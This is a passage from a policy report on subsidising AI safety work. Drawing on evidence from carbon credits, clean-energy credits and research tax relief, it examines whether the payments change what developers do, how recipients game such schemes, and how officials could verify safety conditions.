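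Congress redesigned the electric-car credits in 2022, but this seems to have done little to reduce payments to people who would have bought an electric car anyway. The Congressional Research Service (2025) cites three estimates that put the share of such buyers under the new version between 67 and 77 percent.

Even the additional sales reduced emissions less than they seemed to. Xing and colleagues found that buyers who switched to an electric car would otherwise have bought a fairly efficient gasoline car, averaging 4.2 miles per gallon above the rest of the fleet. An estimate that ignored this would overstate the reduction in emissions by 39 percent. A voluntary safety subsidy could likewise achieve less than it seems to if the developers it persuades to run another evaluation are those whose models were already among the best protected.

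Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, examined the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism, which was meant to support only projects that would not have gone ahead without it. Projects that cut emissions in developing countries earned credits, which they could sell to polluters in rich countries. Each credit allowed the buyer to emit another tonne of carbon dioxide.

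Calel and colleagues collected data on 1,346 Indian wind farms, of which 476 received credits. They looked for subsidised farms that were larger, windier and closer to the electricity grid than an unsubsidised farm built in the same state and year. This let them identify plainly better investments without estimating each farm's profits. In 2011, for example, a 91.8-megawatt farm at Jangi received credits. Ten miles away at Surajbari, a developer built a 7.5-megawatt farm without them, in a less windy spot farther from a substation. If the smaller farm was worth building without credits, the larger one surely was too.

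They found 257 such farms, which accounted for 52 percent of the credits approved for Indian wind power. This is a minimum, since other subsidised farms may also have been profitable but had no suitable neighbour for comparison. A lottery would have given fewer credits to these obviously profitable projects.

The official test for additionality relied on forecasts. An applicant calculated its rate of return with and without the credits, and passed if the return exceeded a benchmark only with them. With a benchmark of 12 percent, a developer that expected to earn 13 percent without credits could pass by reporting 11. The officials who approved projects could not verify the calculations. The Indian authorities also favoured projects that would contribute most to national development, which tended to be large farms in good locations. The scheme's board had limited power and resources to reject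 the projects they sent.

An AI safety agency could easily make the same choice. If it scores applicants on their record and their ability to deliver, it will tend to pick those that need its money least. The British cloud pilot avoids some of this by also scoring how much difference the credits would make, but assessors still have to judge that from what the applicant tells them.

Paying for a wind farm that would have been built anyway normally only wastes money. The carbon credits did further harm because each one allowed a polluter to emit more. Calel and colleagues estimate that the Indian wind credits raised global emissions by 28 million tonnes, assuming that polluters used them all and that the scheme did not encourage other wind farms. A compute discount for developers that pass a safety audit could do similar harm. If the developers would have passed anyway, the public has paid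 for more powerful models and gained no extra safety. A credit for safety research is less risky, since the worst likely result is wasted money.

### The hydrogen credit

American law includes an unusually detailed attempt to require additionality in hydrogen production. Companies can make hydrogen by splitting water with electricity, which produces no carbon dioxide at the plant. But if a hydrogen plant buys the output of an existing wind farm, the wind farm's former customers may turn to gas or coal, which would raise total emissions even though the hydrogen looks clean.

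The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 created a credit of up to $3 per kilogram of clean hydrogen, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Department and IRS Issue Final Regulations for Section 45V Hydrogen Production*. In December 2023 the Treasury proposed three conditions on the electricity, which JD Supra's *Final Section 45V Clean Hydrogen Production Tax Credit Regulations* calls the "three pillars":

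- New supply: the power must come from recently added clean generation.
- Location: the generator must be able to deliver power to the region where the hydrogen plant operates.
- Timing: the plant must match its use of electricity to clean generation in the same period.

Timing is the least obvious of these. A hydrogen plant that runs day and night could buy enough solar power to cover its annual use and still depend on gas every night. Matching its purchases to its use hour by hour would prevent this, but the plant would have to stop at night, store power or buy from more expensive sources.

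Hydrogen companies objected to the proposal. Troutman Pepper Locke's *IRS Issues Final Regulations on Clean Hydrogen Tax Credits* describes the dispute as one between making sure the hydrogen was clean and getting the expensive plants built. The final rules of January 2025 kept the three conditions but eased them. King & Spalding's *Treasury and IRS Issue Final Regulations Implementing Section 45V Clean Hydrogen Production* reports that plants can now use power from certain nuclear stations, from existing clean generators in California and Washington, and from generators that recently began capturing their carbon. Hourly matching starts in 2030, two years later than proposed, and applies to plants already running by then.

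The tax law of July 2025 requires a company to begin building its plant before 2028 to qualify for the credit, instead of before 2033. Hourly matching starts only after that deadline, so companies must decide whether to build before anyone has seen how the rule works in practice.

Both sides of the dispute had a point, because any test for additionality makes two kinds of mistake. Suppose ten developers apply for $10 million each, and only three need the money to do the work. If the government pays them all, it spends $100 million and gets three additional projects, at about $33 million each. A strict test might reject six of the seven that don't need the money and one of the three that do. The government would then spend $30 million and get two additional projects, at $15 million each. The strict test costs less per additional project, but the one it loses may be the most important of the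 three.

Each condition has a rough equivalent in AI. A rule on new supply would stop a developer from counting safety researchers it had hired away from an evaluator. A rule on location would require the safety work to concern the models that pose the danger, not a small research model that nobody uses. A rule on timing would require the version being released to be evaluated beforehand. Officials could check timing fairly easily, but new supply would be much harder to check because no record like a construction date shows whether a researcher adds to the supply.

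### Paying for current practice

Several frontier developers already commission outside tests and publish safety frameworks, so a government that paid them to do so would mostly be paying for the status quo.

Suppose four of five developers already commission and publish an evaluation, and the government offers $15 million to each developer that does so. The four accept and change nothing. If the fifth has a net cost below $15 million, it joins, and the government spends $75 million to change one company's behaviour. If its net cost is $55 million, as in the earlier example with a delayed release, it refuses, and the government spends $60 million without changing any company's behaviour.

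Existing laws make a payment less likely to buy additional safety. *Belt and Suspenders and More* (Houde and Aldy, 2014) points out that some shoppers choose efficient appliances because of legally required energy labels, so a later rebate rewards them for a choice they would have made anyway. Similarly, some American states already require developers to publish safety frameworks, so a federal payment for publishing one would reimburse those developers for obeying state law.

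Paying developers for safety work they already do can be reasonable if they would otherwise do less. Most testing by outsiders is voluntary, and voluntary commitments can weaken quickly, as OpenAI's commitment to its safety team did. If a developer would have cut its safety budget from $100 million to $60 million, a credit that keeps it at $100 million has produced $40 million of extra spending, even though the accounts show no change. But every developer could claim it was about to cut its budget, and Galle's objection to rewarding such threats applies fully here.

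Public money is less likely to be wasted if it pays for a step that few developers now take. The government could offer its $15 million only to developers that publish the outside evaluator's full report, with dangerous details removed. If none of the five does this already, each one that accepts will be changing what it does. Some may have been planning to publish anyway, but the government would at least not be paying for something four of them had already done.

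### Three ways to set the baseline

The government pays only for activity above a baseline. This baseline stands in for *S*₀, which nobody can observe, and each method of setting it has a different flaw.

A historical baseline uses the developer's own past spending, which is easy to calculate from its accounts, and it rewards a careless developer for improving. But as the earlier discussion of ARI's credit showed, a fixed baseline soon goes out of date and a moving one reduces the reward for each increase. If a developer spent $100 million on safety last year and would have spent $200 million this year anyway, a 25 percent credit on the increase costs $25 million and buys no extra safety. A new company has no history, and one that invested early starts with a higher baseline than a rival that neglected safety. Companies seem to notice such drawbacks, as Appelt and colleagues found that the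 share of eligible companies claiming tax relief was about 9 percentage points lower where the relief covered only increases in research spending.

An industry benchmark compares developers with one another. Suppose five developers of equal size spend 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percent of their research budgets on safety, and the government pays for anything above the average of 6 percent. The developer at 10 percent is paid for four percentage points without changing anything. The one at 2 percent could double its share and still get nothing, although its models may be the most dangerous. With so few companies, each one affects the average. If one raises its share by a percentage point, the benchmark rises by a fifth of a point, so the developer loses a fifth of its reward. The government could leave each developer out of its own benchmark, but the developers would still gain as a group if they all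 kept their shares low.

Under a rising standard, the government pays developers for meeting a requirement that goes beyond common practice and tightens over time. In the first two years, it might pay them for publishing the evaluator's full report, and after that only for letting a second evaluator repeat the tests. The government doesn't have to estimate what each developer would have done without the payment, because it only needs to know what developers do now.

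A rising standard is hard to set because somebody has to choose each increase. If officials wait to see what the best developer achieves and then require it of everyone, that developer has a reason to hold back, since doing well this year makes the payment harder to earn next year. If they publish the schedule years ahead, developers can plan for it, but the requirements may be trivial or impossible by the time they apply. Officials took more than a decade to propose rules on what counts as research, so they would struggle to update a safety standard every year.

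For frontier developers, a rising standard still looks like the best of the three. There are few enough of them that officials can know what each one does, and their spending grows too fast for past spending to be a useful baseline. Most small organisations would do far less safety work without public money, so giving them a simple grant with no baseline may waste less money than the paperwork needed to calculate a baseline.

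Governments can also learn how much their money changes. The British cloud pilot provides for drawing lots if too many companies apply. Comparing the winners with the losers later would give officials a good estimate of what the credits achieved, since only luck would separate the two groups. Where a scheme has an asset limit, as the British tax reform does, officials can compare companies just above and just below it, if enough fall close to the limit. Neither method works for frontier developers, which are too few and too different from one another. To judge whether a payment had changed a frontier developer's behaviour, officials would need evidence of its plans from before the offer, such as internal budgets and release schedules. Even then, they would be making the kind of judgement that failed with the wind farms.

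## How recipients game subsidies

A developer can also meet the condition for a subsidy without doing what the government wanted. As with additionality, the best evidence comes from other fields, in this case research tax relief, fuel credits and carbon markets. Companies have gamed those schemes in four ways:

- fraud, which means lying to get the money, for example by claiming for research that nobody did
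- relabelling, which means reporting existing spending under a subsidised heading without changing what they do
- exploiting a definition, by doing what the law literally rewards when its authors plainly wanted something else
- creating a problem so that somebody will pay them to solve it

Fraud is a crime, and relabelling can be one. The other two are often lawful, so officials have to change the rules to stop them, not just check claims more carefully.

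### False and mistaken claims

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, first estimated that error and fraud in research tax relief cost £336 million in 2020–21. It raised the estimate to £1.13 billion after inspecting a random sample of claims from small and medium-sized companies, according to the Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* (2023). Inspectors who look only at suspicious claims will miss the bad ones that look normal.

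HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) describes a second sample of claims, from 2021–22. In 30 percent of them the company had done no qualifying research, and in another 21 percent it had done some but claimed too much. Inspectors saw signs of fraud in fewer than 10 percent of cases, so most of the companies that overclaimed seem to have been mistaken or careless.

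HMRC gives the invented example of a small restaurant whose adviser says that developing recipes counts as research. The restaurant receives £4,000 in tax relief and pays the adviser £1,600. A year later, HMRC rejects the claim, and the restaurant has to repay the full £4,000 with interest. In a sample of real claims, 28 percent of the relief claimed by companies with a specialist adviser was invalid, compared with 21 percent for companies without one.

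Since August 2023, companies have had to claim online, describe their research on a detailed form, and name their adviser and the company officer responsible for the claim. About half of them had previously sent no supporting information. HMRC stopped paying most relief into advisers' bank accounts, because more than 90 percent of the claims with signs of fraud used an account in somebody else's name. It also increased its staff for this work from about 100 to over 500, and checked 17 percent of claims in 2023–24, up from 10 percent a year earlier.

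| Tax year | Share of relief lost to error and fraud | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 16.7% | £1.13 billion |
| 2021–22 | 17.6% | £1.34 billion |
| 2022–23 | 9.9% | £759 million |
| 2023–24 | 6.4% | £493 million |
| 2024–25 and 2025–26 | 5.3% (illustrative) | – |

The figure for 2022–23 comes from the National Audit Office, and those for later years come from HMRC's annual report of July 2026. HMRC projected the 5.3 percent from the expected effect of its measures rather than estimating it from a new sample. In 2023–24 the loss was still 11.1 percent in the scheme for small and medium-sized companies, compared with 3.2 percent in the one used mainly by large companies. The government's auditor qualified HMRC's accounts for 2025–26 because fraud and error in the relief remained material.

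Some of the improvement came from companies that stopped claiming. The number of claims fell by 21 percent in 2022–23. It fell by another 17 percent in 2024–25, although total relief rose to £8.2 billion (Ingham 2026, *R&D tax credit claims fall 17 per cent*). HMRC found that the value of claims fell most among those for less than £20,000 of spending and in industries where it expects little research, such as hospitality. That suggests many of the missing claims were invalid, but nobody knows how many small companies gave up on valid ones.

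An AI developer could commit fraud by claiming for safety tests it never ran, or by billing two governments for the same computing time. Both are predictions. Frontier developers would run a high risk of exposure because they are few and well known. Among small companies, mistaken claims seem more likely than fraud. An adviser working on commission could persuade a start-up that correcting its chatbot's answers counts as alignment research, and the start-up might sincerely believe it.

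### Relabelling at a threshold

China's InnoCom programme cuts the corporate income tax rate from the standard 25 percent to 15 percent for companies that qualify by spending a set share of their revenue on research. Since 2008 the threshold has been 6 percent of revenue for small companies, 4 percent for medium-sized ones and 3 percent for large ones. Economists call a sudden jump in a payment at a threshold like this a notch or a cliff.

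Suppose a large company has revenue of 1 billion RMB, a profit of 100 million and research spending of 29 million, which is 1 million short of the threshold. If it reports another 1 million of research, its tax bill falls by about 10 million. It could hire more scientists, or relabel 1 million of office costs as research if an inspector might accept them.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year to count how many companies reported each ratio of research to revenue. Small companies clustered at 6 percent, medium-sized ones at 4 percent and large ones at 3 percent, each group only at its own threshold for the tax cut. Large foreign-owned companies showed no such clustering, called bunching, until the 2008 reform ended their separate low tax rates.

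Chen and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the companies too far from the threshold to be affected by it, and used it to predict how many companies there would have been at each ratio without the threshold. They compared this prediction with the actual numbers and estimated that the programme raised reported research in 2011 by 10 percent among small companies near the threshold, 17 percent among medium-sized ones and 25 percent among large ones.

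Chen and colleagues used Chinese accounting rules to separate real research from relabelling. Companies report research under administrative expenses, alongside items such as managers' salaries and business travel. If a company relabels office costs as research, its other administrative expenses fall. The study found that these other expenses fell abruptly at each threshold. At large companies the fall was 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Reported sales and other kinds of cost did not change at the thresholds.

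Chen and colleagues then built a model in which each company weighs the cost of doing more research against the risk of relabelling. They estimate that large companies relabelled 24.2 percent of their total reported research. The share varied from 4 percent for a company near the bottom of the range to 42 percent for one near the top. Real research at the typical company that joined the programme still rose by 16 percent. Some of the fall in administrative expenses may also have been legitimate, because companies with more at stake may have started recording their research properly.

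The closest AI counterpart is booking product work as safety research. Under the looser reading of ARI's proposed credit, the developer in the earlier example could collect $25.25 million by moving $1 million of ordinary product testing into its safety accounts. This is also a prediction, but the incentive is even stronger than in the Chinese case, and the line between safety and product work is at least as blurred as the line between research and office costs.

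Relabelling by AI developers would also be harder to detect. Chen and colleagues detected relabelling from the gap it left in the administrative expenses of thousands of companies. If a developer with a research budget of $10 billion relabelled $25 million of it as safety, its reported spending on other research would fall by a quarter of 1 percent, and there would be too few developers to show a statistical pattern.

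Companies may also change their apparent size in response to a threshold. Canada's compute fund excludes companies with 500 or more employees, so a larger company could set up a small one to apply. If a safety condition covered only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, a developer could stop just below the limit and continue the training later under another model's name. Both are predictions, and the Chinese evidence is mildly reassuring. Companies there could have qualified with less research by overstating their sales to enter a larger size group, but Chen and colleagues found no sign that they did. But Chinese tax officials can check a company's reported sales against invoices from its business partners, and no independent party keeps a similar record of how a developer trained its models.

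### Black liquor

In 2005 the US Congress created a tax credit to encourage the use of alternative fuels in transport. A company could earn 50 cents for each gallon of alternative fuel it mixed with a conventional fuel such as diesel. According to Recycling Today, paper mills had by then spent more than 70 years burning an alternative fuel called black liquor, the liquid left over from turning wood into pulp.

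The credit was for mixtures, so black liquor on its own did not qualify. The Sun Journal reported that some paper companies realised late in 2008 that they could qualify by adding a little diesel. The mixture was about 99.9 percent black liquor and 0.1 percent diesel, according to ResourceWise, which sells industry data. At that ratio, a mill earned about $500 for each gallon of diesel it added.

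Two features of the law made this possible. The credit was not limited to vehicle fuel, according to a Senate Finance Committee document, so burning the mixture in a mill's boiler counted. And if the credit exceeded the fuel tax a company owed, the government paid it the difference, so a mill that owed no fuel tax could collect the whole amount. The IRS's *Black Liquor; Calculating the Claim* (2010) shows that government lawyers had to consider whether the credit covered the water and chemicals in the liquor.

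International Paper claimed $1.7 billion for 2009 alone from a credit for burning black liquor mixed with fossil fuel (Martin 2012, *Some Paper Companies*). The public got almost nothing in return, since the mills would have burned the black liquor anyway. Mills that had not previously added fossil fuel to the liquor burned slightly more fossil fuel because of the credit.

A developer could respond to a badly drafted safety credit in much the same way. Suppose a law gave a tax credit for the full cost of any training run that included an outside safety test. A developer planning to spend $1 billion on training could commission a test for $100,000 and claim the credit for the whole run. The test, like the diesel, would be a small addition made to qualify for the credit. No such law exists, so this is a prediction, but a credit for data centres that depended on a safety evaluation would have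 a similar structure.

### Refined coal and known tests

Another American credit paid about $7 a ton for "refined coal", which is coal sprayed with chemicals to make it burn more cleanly. According to Resources for the Future, a research institute, the law required a 20 percent cut in nitrogen oxides and a 40 percent cut in either sulphur dioxide or mercury. Companies could prove these cuts in a laboratory instead of measuring a power plant's emissions, and most did.

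Prest and Krupnick (2020), in *How Clean is “Refined Coal”?*, compared emissions at nearly all American coal-burning power plants and found that refined coal achieved only about half of the cuts the law required. The refined coal tax credit cost taxpayers nearly $1 billion a year, and its total costs were more than seven times its benefits. Project Finance NewsWire's *Refined coal credits draw fire* adds that a company did not have to repeat the full laboratory test as long as the sulphur and mercury content of its coal stayed within 10 percent of the original sample, so it could keep claiming the credit for years on one favourable result.

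The companies could pass the test described in the rules without cheating, but the test poorly predicted what happened in a power plant. A safety evaluation has the same weakness if the developer knows the questions. The developer can train a model to refuse those particular requests, but the model may still answer when a user words them differently.

AI companies have already tuned models to known performance tests to gain publicity. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high score for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version Meta released ranked far lower when LMArena added it. A developer would probably tune a model to a safety test in the same way to earn a subsidy.

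A developer can achieve the same result without any tuning by disclosing evaluations selectively. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20 percent chance of passing any one evaluation, because each evaluator tries different attacks and may miss the problem. A developer that commissions five independent evaluations has a 67 percent chance of at least one pass. If the subsidy requires it to publish a successful evaluation, it can publish that one and withhold the failures, even though every evaluator was honest. Partial disclosure is already documented in OpenAI's summaries of outside tests, but that does not show that the company hides failures.

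A developer that knew which evaluator was the least thorough could save money by choosing it. Brundage and colleagues warn about lenient auditors in AI, which are still a prediction, but experiments with pollution auditors have documented the problem in other industries. The British advisers who worked on commission had a similar motive to approve weak claims.

### Making a gas in order to destroy it

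Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas called HFC-23. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme, factories could earn carbon credits by destroying the gas instead of releasing it.

Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* puts the cost of destroying the gas at less than €1 for the equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008. Suppose a tonne of HFC-23 counts as 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and each credit sells for €10. The factory receives €100,000 for destroying that tonne, which costs it less than €10,000, so it has a reason to produce more waste.

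*Perverse incentives under the CDM*, an early evaluation of these projects, found that factories made significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. The clearest case came later, from Russia, under a sister scheme called Joint Implementation. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) studied three Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas. In 2011 the projects removed safeguards from their official documents, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. They then produced more waste gas than ever before.

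Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) notes that at least two plants produced more waste gases without a matching rise in their main product, so business growth alone would not explain the increase. Kollmuss told The Daily Star that the researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the facts. The same Daily Star article reports that Michael Yulkin, a Russian carbon-market specialist, rejected their findings.

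The damage across the whole market is also disputed. A Resources for the Future study, reported by Carbon Pulse, found that some factories increased production between 2001 and 2004, when officials were measuring the baselines for future credits. Those factories later received too many credits, but others received too few, so the errors may have cancelled out. If they did, the climate was not harmed overall, but some factories may still have gamed their baselines.

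An AI developer could increase its future subsidies by doing less safety work during the period used to set its baseline. Suppose a government announces a 25 percent credit on safety spending above the 2027 level. A developer that normally spends $100 million a year postpones $30 million of work from 2027 to 2028, which lowers its baseline to $70 million. It then collects $15 million in 2028 and $7.5 million in every later year, although it has only delayed some of its safety work.

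A payment for each danger removed would be closer to the case of the Russian factories. If a government paid $50,000 for every serious flaw that a developer found and fixed before release, and a typical fix cost $10,000, the developer would gain $40,000 from a typical flaw. It could increase the number of flaws without planting any, by taking less care to prevent them earlier in training. This is a prediction, and a frontier developer would have strong commercial reasons to limit flaws in its models, whereas the factories had no such reason to limit a waste gas that they were going to burn.

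### Design features, remedies and their costs

| Design feature | Gaming it invites | Remedy | Cost to honest applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment that jumps at a threshold | Relabelling just enough to qualify; splitting companies or models | Gradual payments; counting related companies and models together | Less reward for reaching the full standard; start-ups with large investors may not qualify |
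| Vague definition | Relabelling; token changes such as the diesel | Narrow lists; rulings in advance | Delay; no money for unusual but useful research |
| Self-reporting | Fraud and careless claims | Detailed forms; more checks | Paperwork and late payment |
| Public test | Tuning to the test | Unpublished questions; repeated tests of the released model | Less chance to prepare; higher fees |
| Choice of evaluator and of what to publish | Lenient evaluators; hidden failures | Evaluators assigned by officials; publication of every result | Less control over secrets; bad publicity for thorough testers |
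| Payment for each harm removed | Creating or keeping problems | A cap on payments | Too little money for applicants whose problems are real |

Replacing a threshold with gradual payments may cost more tax revenue if companies relabel other spending as research. Chen and colleagues compared the Chinese programme with an American-style tax credit. For each 1 percent increase in real research, the Chinese programme lost 2.5 percent of tax revenue. The credit would lose 0.15 percent if nobody relabelled, but 4.13 percent if companies relabelled as much as they did in China. The two policies break even when relabelled spending makes up about 14 percent of reported research.

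Inspectors can examine only a limited number of companies closely. China's programme requires companies to apply and pass a special audit. Any company can claim an ordinary credit, so the same inspectors would have to cover many more claims. This is a good argument for a threshold in a scheme with thousands of small recipients, but it matters less for frontier developers, because officials could inspect every one of them. Even in China, the entry requirements kept out many companies. In 2011, about half of the large companies that could have raised their research to reach the threshold did not join.

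Congress could have stopped the paper mills by limiting the credit to vehicle fuel, or to fuel that a company had not used before. A narrow definition of AI safety work, however, would quickly go out of date and exclude the new methods that most need support. Advance rulings are more flexible. In May 2026 HMRC began a free, voluntary pilot that lets smaller companies ask about difficult parts of a claim before they submit it, according to ACCA's *Research and Development tax relief update*. Tax Adviser's *R&D* (2025) reports complaints from tax technicians that the existing system took too much time and money and still left businesses uncertain. If a ruling on a safety project took months, the developer might release the model before receiving it.

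The British crackdown also hurt companies that had done nothing wrong. In 2023–24 the average check took 246 days, and in 23 percent of cases HMRC found nothing to adjust. Complaints doubled to 423, and HMRC upheld 207 of the 475 it resolved that year. Some companies lost their relief because they had mistyped a tax reference or a date on the new form. HMRC has accepted corrections of such errors only since July 2025, according to its *Research and Development (R&D) Communication Forum Minutes*, and in April 2026 it was still writing to companies it had turned down earlier. An eight-month wait for the money might force a five-person evaluation company to close, though a large developer could manage it.

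Keeping test questions secret makes tuning harder, but an honest developer then can't check its own model beforehand or easily challenge a failure. Officials could publish the topics and some sample questions but hold back the rest. They should also test the version the public uses and retest it after important changes, which the refined coal rules did not require. If each test cost $3 million, monthly tests would cost a developer $36 million a year, so the rules would need to define which changes are important, giving developers another definition to exploit.

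Requiring developers to register every outside evaluation before it begins, and to publish all the results, would stop them from hiding failures. But the developer that searches hardest for problems will usually have the most failures to publish. If the public or the agency treats a long list of problems as a sign of a bad developer, careful developers will commission fewer tests. The payment should therefore depend on publishing and fixing what the tests find, with no bonus for a short list.

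A cap would have limited the profit from HFC-23, and the timing of the Russian increase suggests that the safeguards worked until the projects removed them. A government that paid developers to fix flaws could likewise set a maximum payment for each model. A developer that acquired an unusually faulty model by buying another company would then have to pay for some of the repairs itself. Paying only slightly more than a repair costs would remove most of the temptation without a cap, but officials would have to rely on developers to tell them the cost.

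## How a safety condition can be verified

Most remedies for gaming require someone who can tell whether a developer has met the condition. An official can easily confirm online that a company has published a safety framework, but as of late 2026 nobody can certify that a frontier model is safe. A government that pays for safety therefore has to choose a condition that demands more than publication but less than proof of safety. Its choice depends on who checks compliance, how often they catch false claims and what the developer loses when caught.

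### From a published document to a safe system

| Condition | Evidence needed | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer published a document | The document | It may be vague, or the developer may ignore it |
| The developer spent money on safety | Payroll, invoices and accounts | The money may have bought nothing useful |
| An evaluator ran a test | The evaluator's records | The test may have been weak, or on a different version of the model |
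| The model passed the test | The results, preferably repeated by somebody else | The model may fail in situations the test left out |
| The system is safe | None that anyone can yet supply | – |

The conditions near the top of the table are easy to verify because they concern things the developer has already done, which leave records. The further down the table a condition is, the more it depends on somebody's judgement. To confirm that a model passed a test, for example, an official must trust whoever chose the questions and the pass mark. Judging whether a model is safe requires predicting how it will behave with millions of users, some hostile, in situations nobody has tried.

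Even a published document can be hard to check for completeness. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's proposal for federal law on frontier AI. Under the proposal, a developer would write its own safety framework, report on how it followed the framework and decide what to leave out of the public version. An annual audit would check whether the developer had followed its framework, but not whether the report was complete. Khan suggests that developers also file an unredacted version with a regulator.

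The ranking has exceptions. It is easy to verify that a developer has kept its model's weights off the internet, and this condition stops people from downloading the model and removing its safeguards. But few conditions are both this easy to check and this informative.

### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a developer receives a subsidy *S* for meeting a condition that costs it *c*. If it complies, it gains *S* − *c*. If it takes the money without complying, somebody catches it with probability *q*, and it must then repay *S* and pay a penalty *F*. It can therefore expect to gain *S* − *q*(*S* + *F*). Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

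*c* ≤ *q*(*S* + *F*).

If compliance costs $20 million, the subsidy is $50 million and a developer caught cheating only has to repay the subsidy, the chance of detection must be at least 40 percent to make cheating unprofitable on average. A $50 million penalty on top of repayment reduces this to 20 percent. The British tax authority checked 17 percent of claims for research tax relief in 2023–24. At that rate, the penalty would have to be about $68 million, even if checks caught every false claim they examined.

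A late repayment is also worth less to the government. If officials take three years to discover the breach and charge no interest, repaying $50 million costs the developer about $38 million in today's money, at a discount rate of 10 percent a year. Without a penalty, the chance of detection would have to be 53 percent to deter a breach.

A larger subsidy makes honesty easier to enforce among developers that can afford to comply, because all of them receive it but only those caught cheating lose it. It also attracts developers that never meant to comply. The developer in the earlier example that needed $55 million to take part in an evaluation programme would lose money by accepting $50 million and complying, so it would choose between a false claim and no claim. If the only consequence is repayment, a false claim is profitable unless detection is certain. If there is also a $50 million penalty,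 the chance of detection must be at least 50 percent to make a false claim unprofitable. The developers with the highest costs, which may have the most powerful models, therefore need the closest checking.

Very large penalties could make up for rare checks, but inspectors make mistakes. If they wrongly find an honest developer in breach with probability *e*, the condition becomes *c* ≤ (*q* − *e*)(*S* + *F*). With an error rate of 10 percent and a $50 million penalty, the required chance of detection rises from 20 to 30 percent. If the penalty were more than $250 million, the risk of a mistaken finding would mean that honest developers lost money on average by complying with the safety condition, and they would stop applying.

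Officials catch a breach only if they check the developer and the check reveals it. If they check half of all recipients and a check reveals 60 percent of breaches, *q*, the chance of catching a breach, is only 30 percent. A check should almost always reveal a missing document, but nobody knows how often a safety evaluation misses a dangerous model. Officials can therefore use the formula to set penalties for failing to run a test, but they would have to guess *q* if the condition were that the model is safe.

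### Claims without a monitoring plan

A condition can be simple to check and still go unchecked for years. Section 45Q of the US tax code gives companies a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they capture and store underground, including in oil fields, where the gas helps push out more oil. Because storage doesn't help the climate if the gas leaks, companies claiming the credit needed a plan, approved by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for monitoring the site and reporting how much gas stayed there.

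In April 2020 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, reported on about $1 billion of credits that companies had claimed since 2010. Ten companies had claimed nearly all of it, and seven of them had no approved plan. The IRS had disallowed about $531 million of the roughly $894 million claimed without one.

The IRS only had to compare the names of ten companies with the EPA's list of approved plans to find these claims, without measuring any gas. A safety subsidy could fail in the same way if a tax authority paid the claims and another agency kept the evaluations. The simplest protection is to require a certificate number on the claim form and refuse payment until the certifying agency has confirmed it.

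The inspector general's findings also don't show whether the gas leaked, since a company without a plan may have stored every tonne safely and a company with one may have a leak that its instruments missed. Requiring a plan was only a proxy for safe storage, but it was a better one than a developer's promise to be careful, because the plan required measurements at the site.

The Treasury's final rules of January 2021 let companies that inject gas into oil fields follow an international technical standard instead of an EPA plan, provided an independent engineer or geologist certifies the amount stored. The EPA plan remained compulsory for storage elsewhere. In September 2025, the EPA proposed to end most of its greenhouse gas reporting, including for underground storage. The IRS responded in December with a temporary rule that let companies use a private certificate for 2025 if the EPA's reporting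 system did not open in time.

A private certifier can keep a scheme running when a public agency withdraws, and may know more than a tax inspector. But the company claiming the credit chooses and pays the certifier, and evidence from India suggests that this arrangement can make an audit unreliable.

### Changing who pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its most polluting factories to have outside auditors measure their emissions. The factories used to choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who reported illegal pollution risked losing the next year's work. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

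The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to the new system. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Soon after the audit, they sent engineers to some of the factories, without warning the auditors, to measure the same chimneys and pipes again. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The other factories kept the old system, but engineers also checked some of their audits.

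Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met a limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from finding more honest people.

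Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the factories' readings varied). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most reason to fear an honest report. The drop in pollution matters for a safety subsidy because more truthful certificates would achieve little if developers kept releasing the same models.

The experiment changed the auditors' assignment, pay and supervision together, so it can't show which change had the largest effect. More inspections don't always help. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo et al., 2018) found that roughly doubling inspections at Gujarati factories did little to reduce pollution. Most of the extra visits were random, whereas the regulator already aimed its own visits at the factories it suspected of extreme pollution, the only ones it usually punished severely.

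An AI subsidy could copy the 2013 system fairly directly. An agency would assign an evaluator to each model, pay the evaluator a fixed fee, and have another team repeat some of the tests on a stored copy of the same version. If five developers each released four models a year and every evaluation cost $3 million, the evaluations would cost $60 million a year. Repeating one in five would add $12 million.

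Repeating an AI test is less conclusive than measuring a chimney's emissions again. Two competent teams may try different attacks on the same model and reach different results, so a bonus for agreement could reward evaluators for using the same narrow tests. It would be safer to check whether a second team can reproduce the problems the first one reported, and whether the first one missed problems its agreed methods should have found. Random assignment also requires several evaluators with similar skills, because an expert in computer security can't replace a biologist in testing whether a model helps with biological weapons.

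### What AI evaluations can establish

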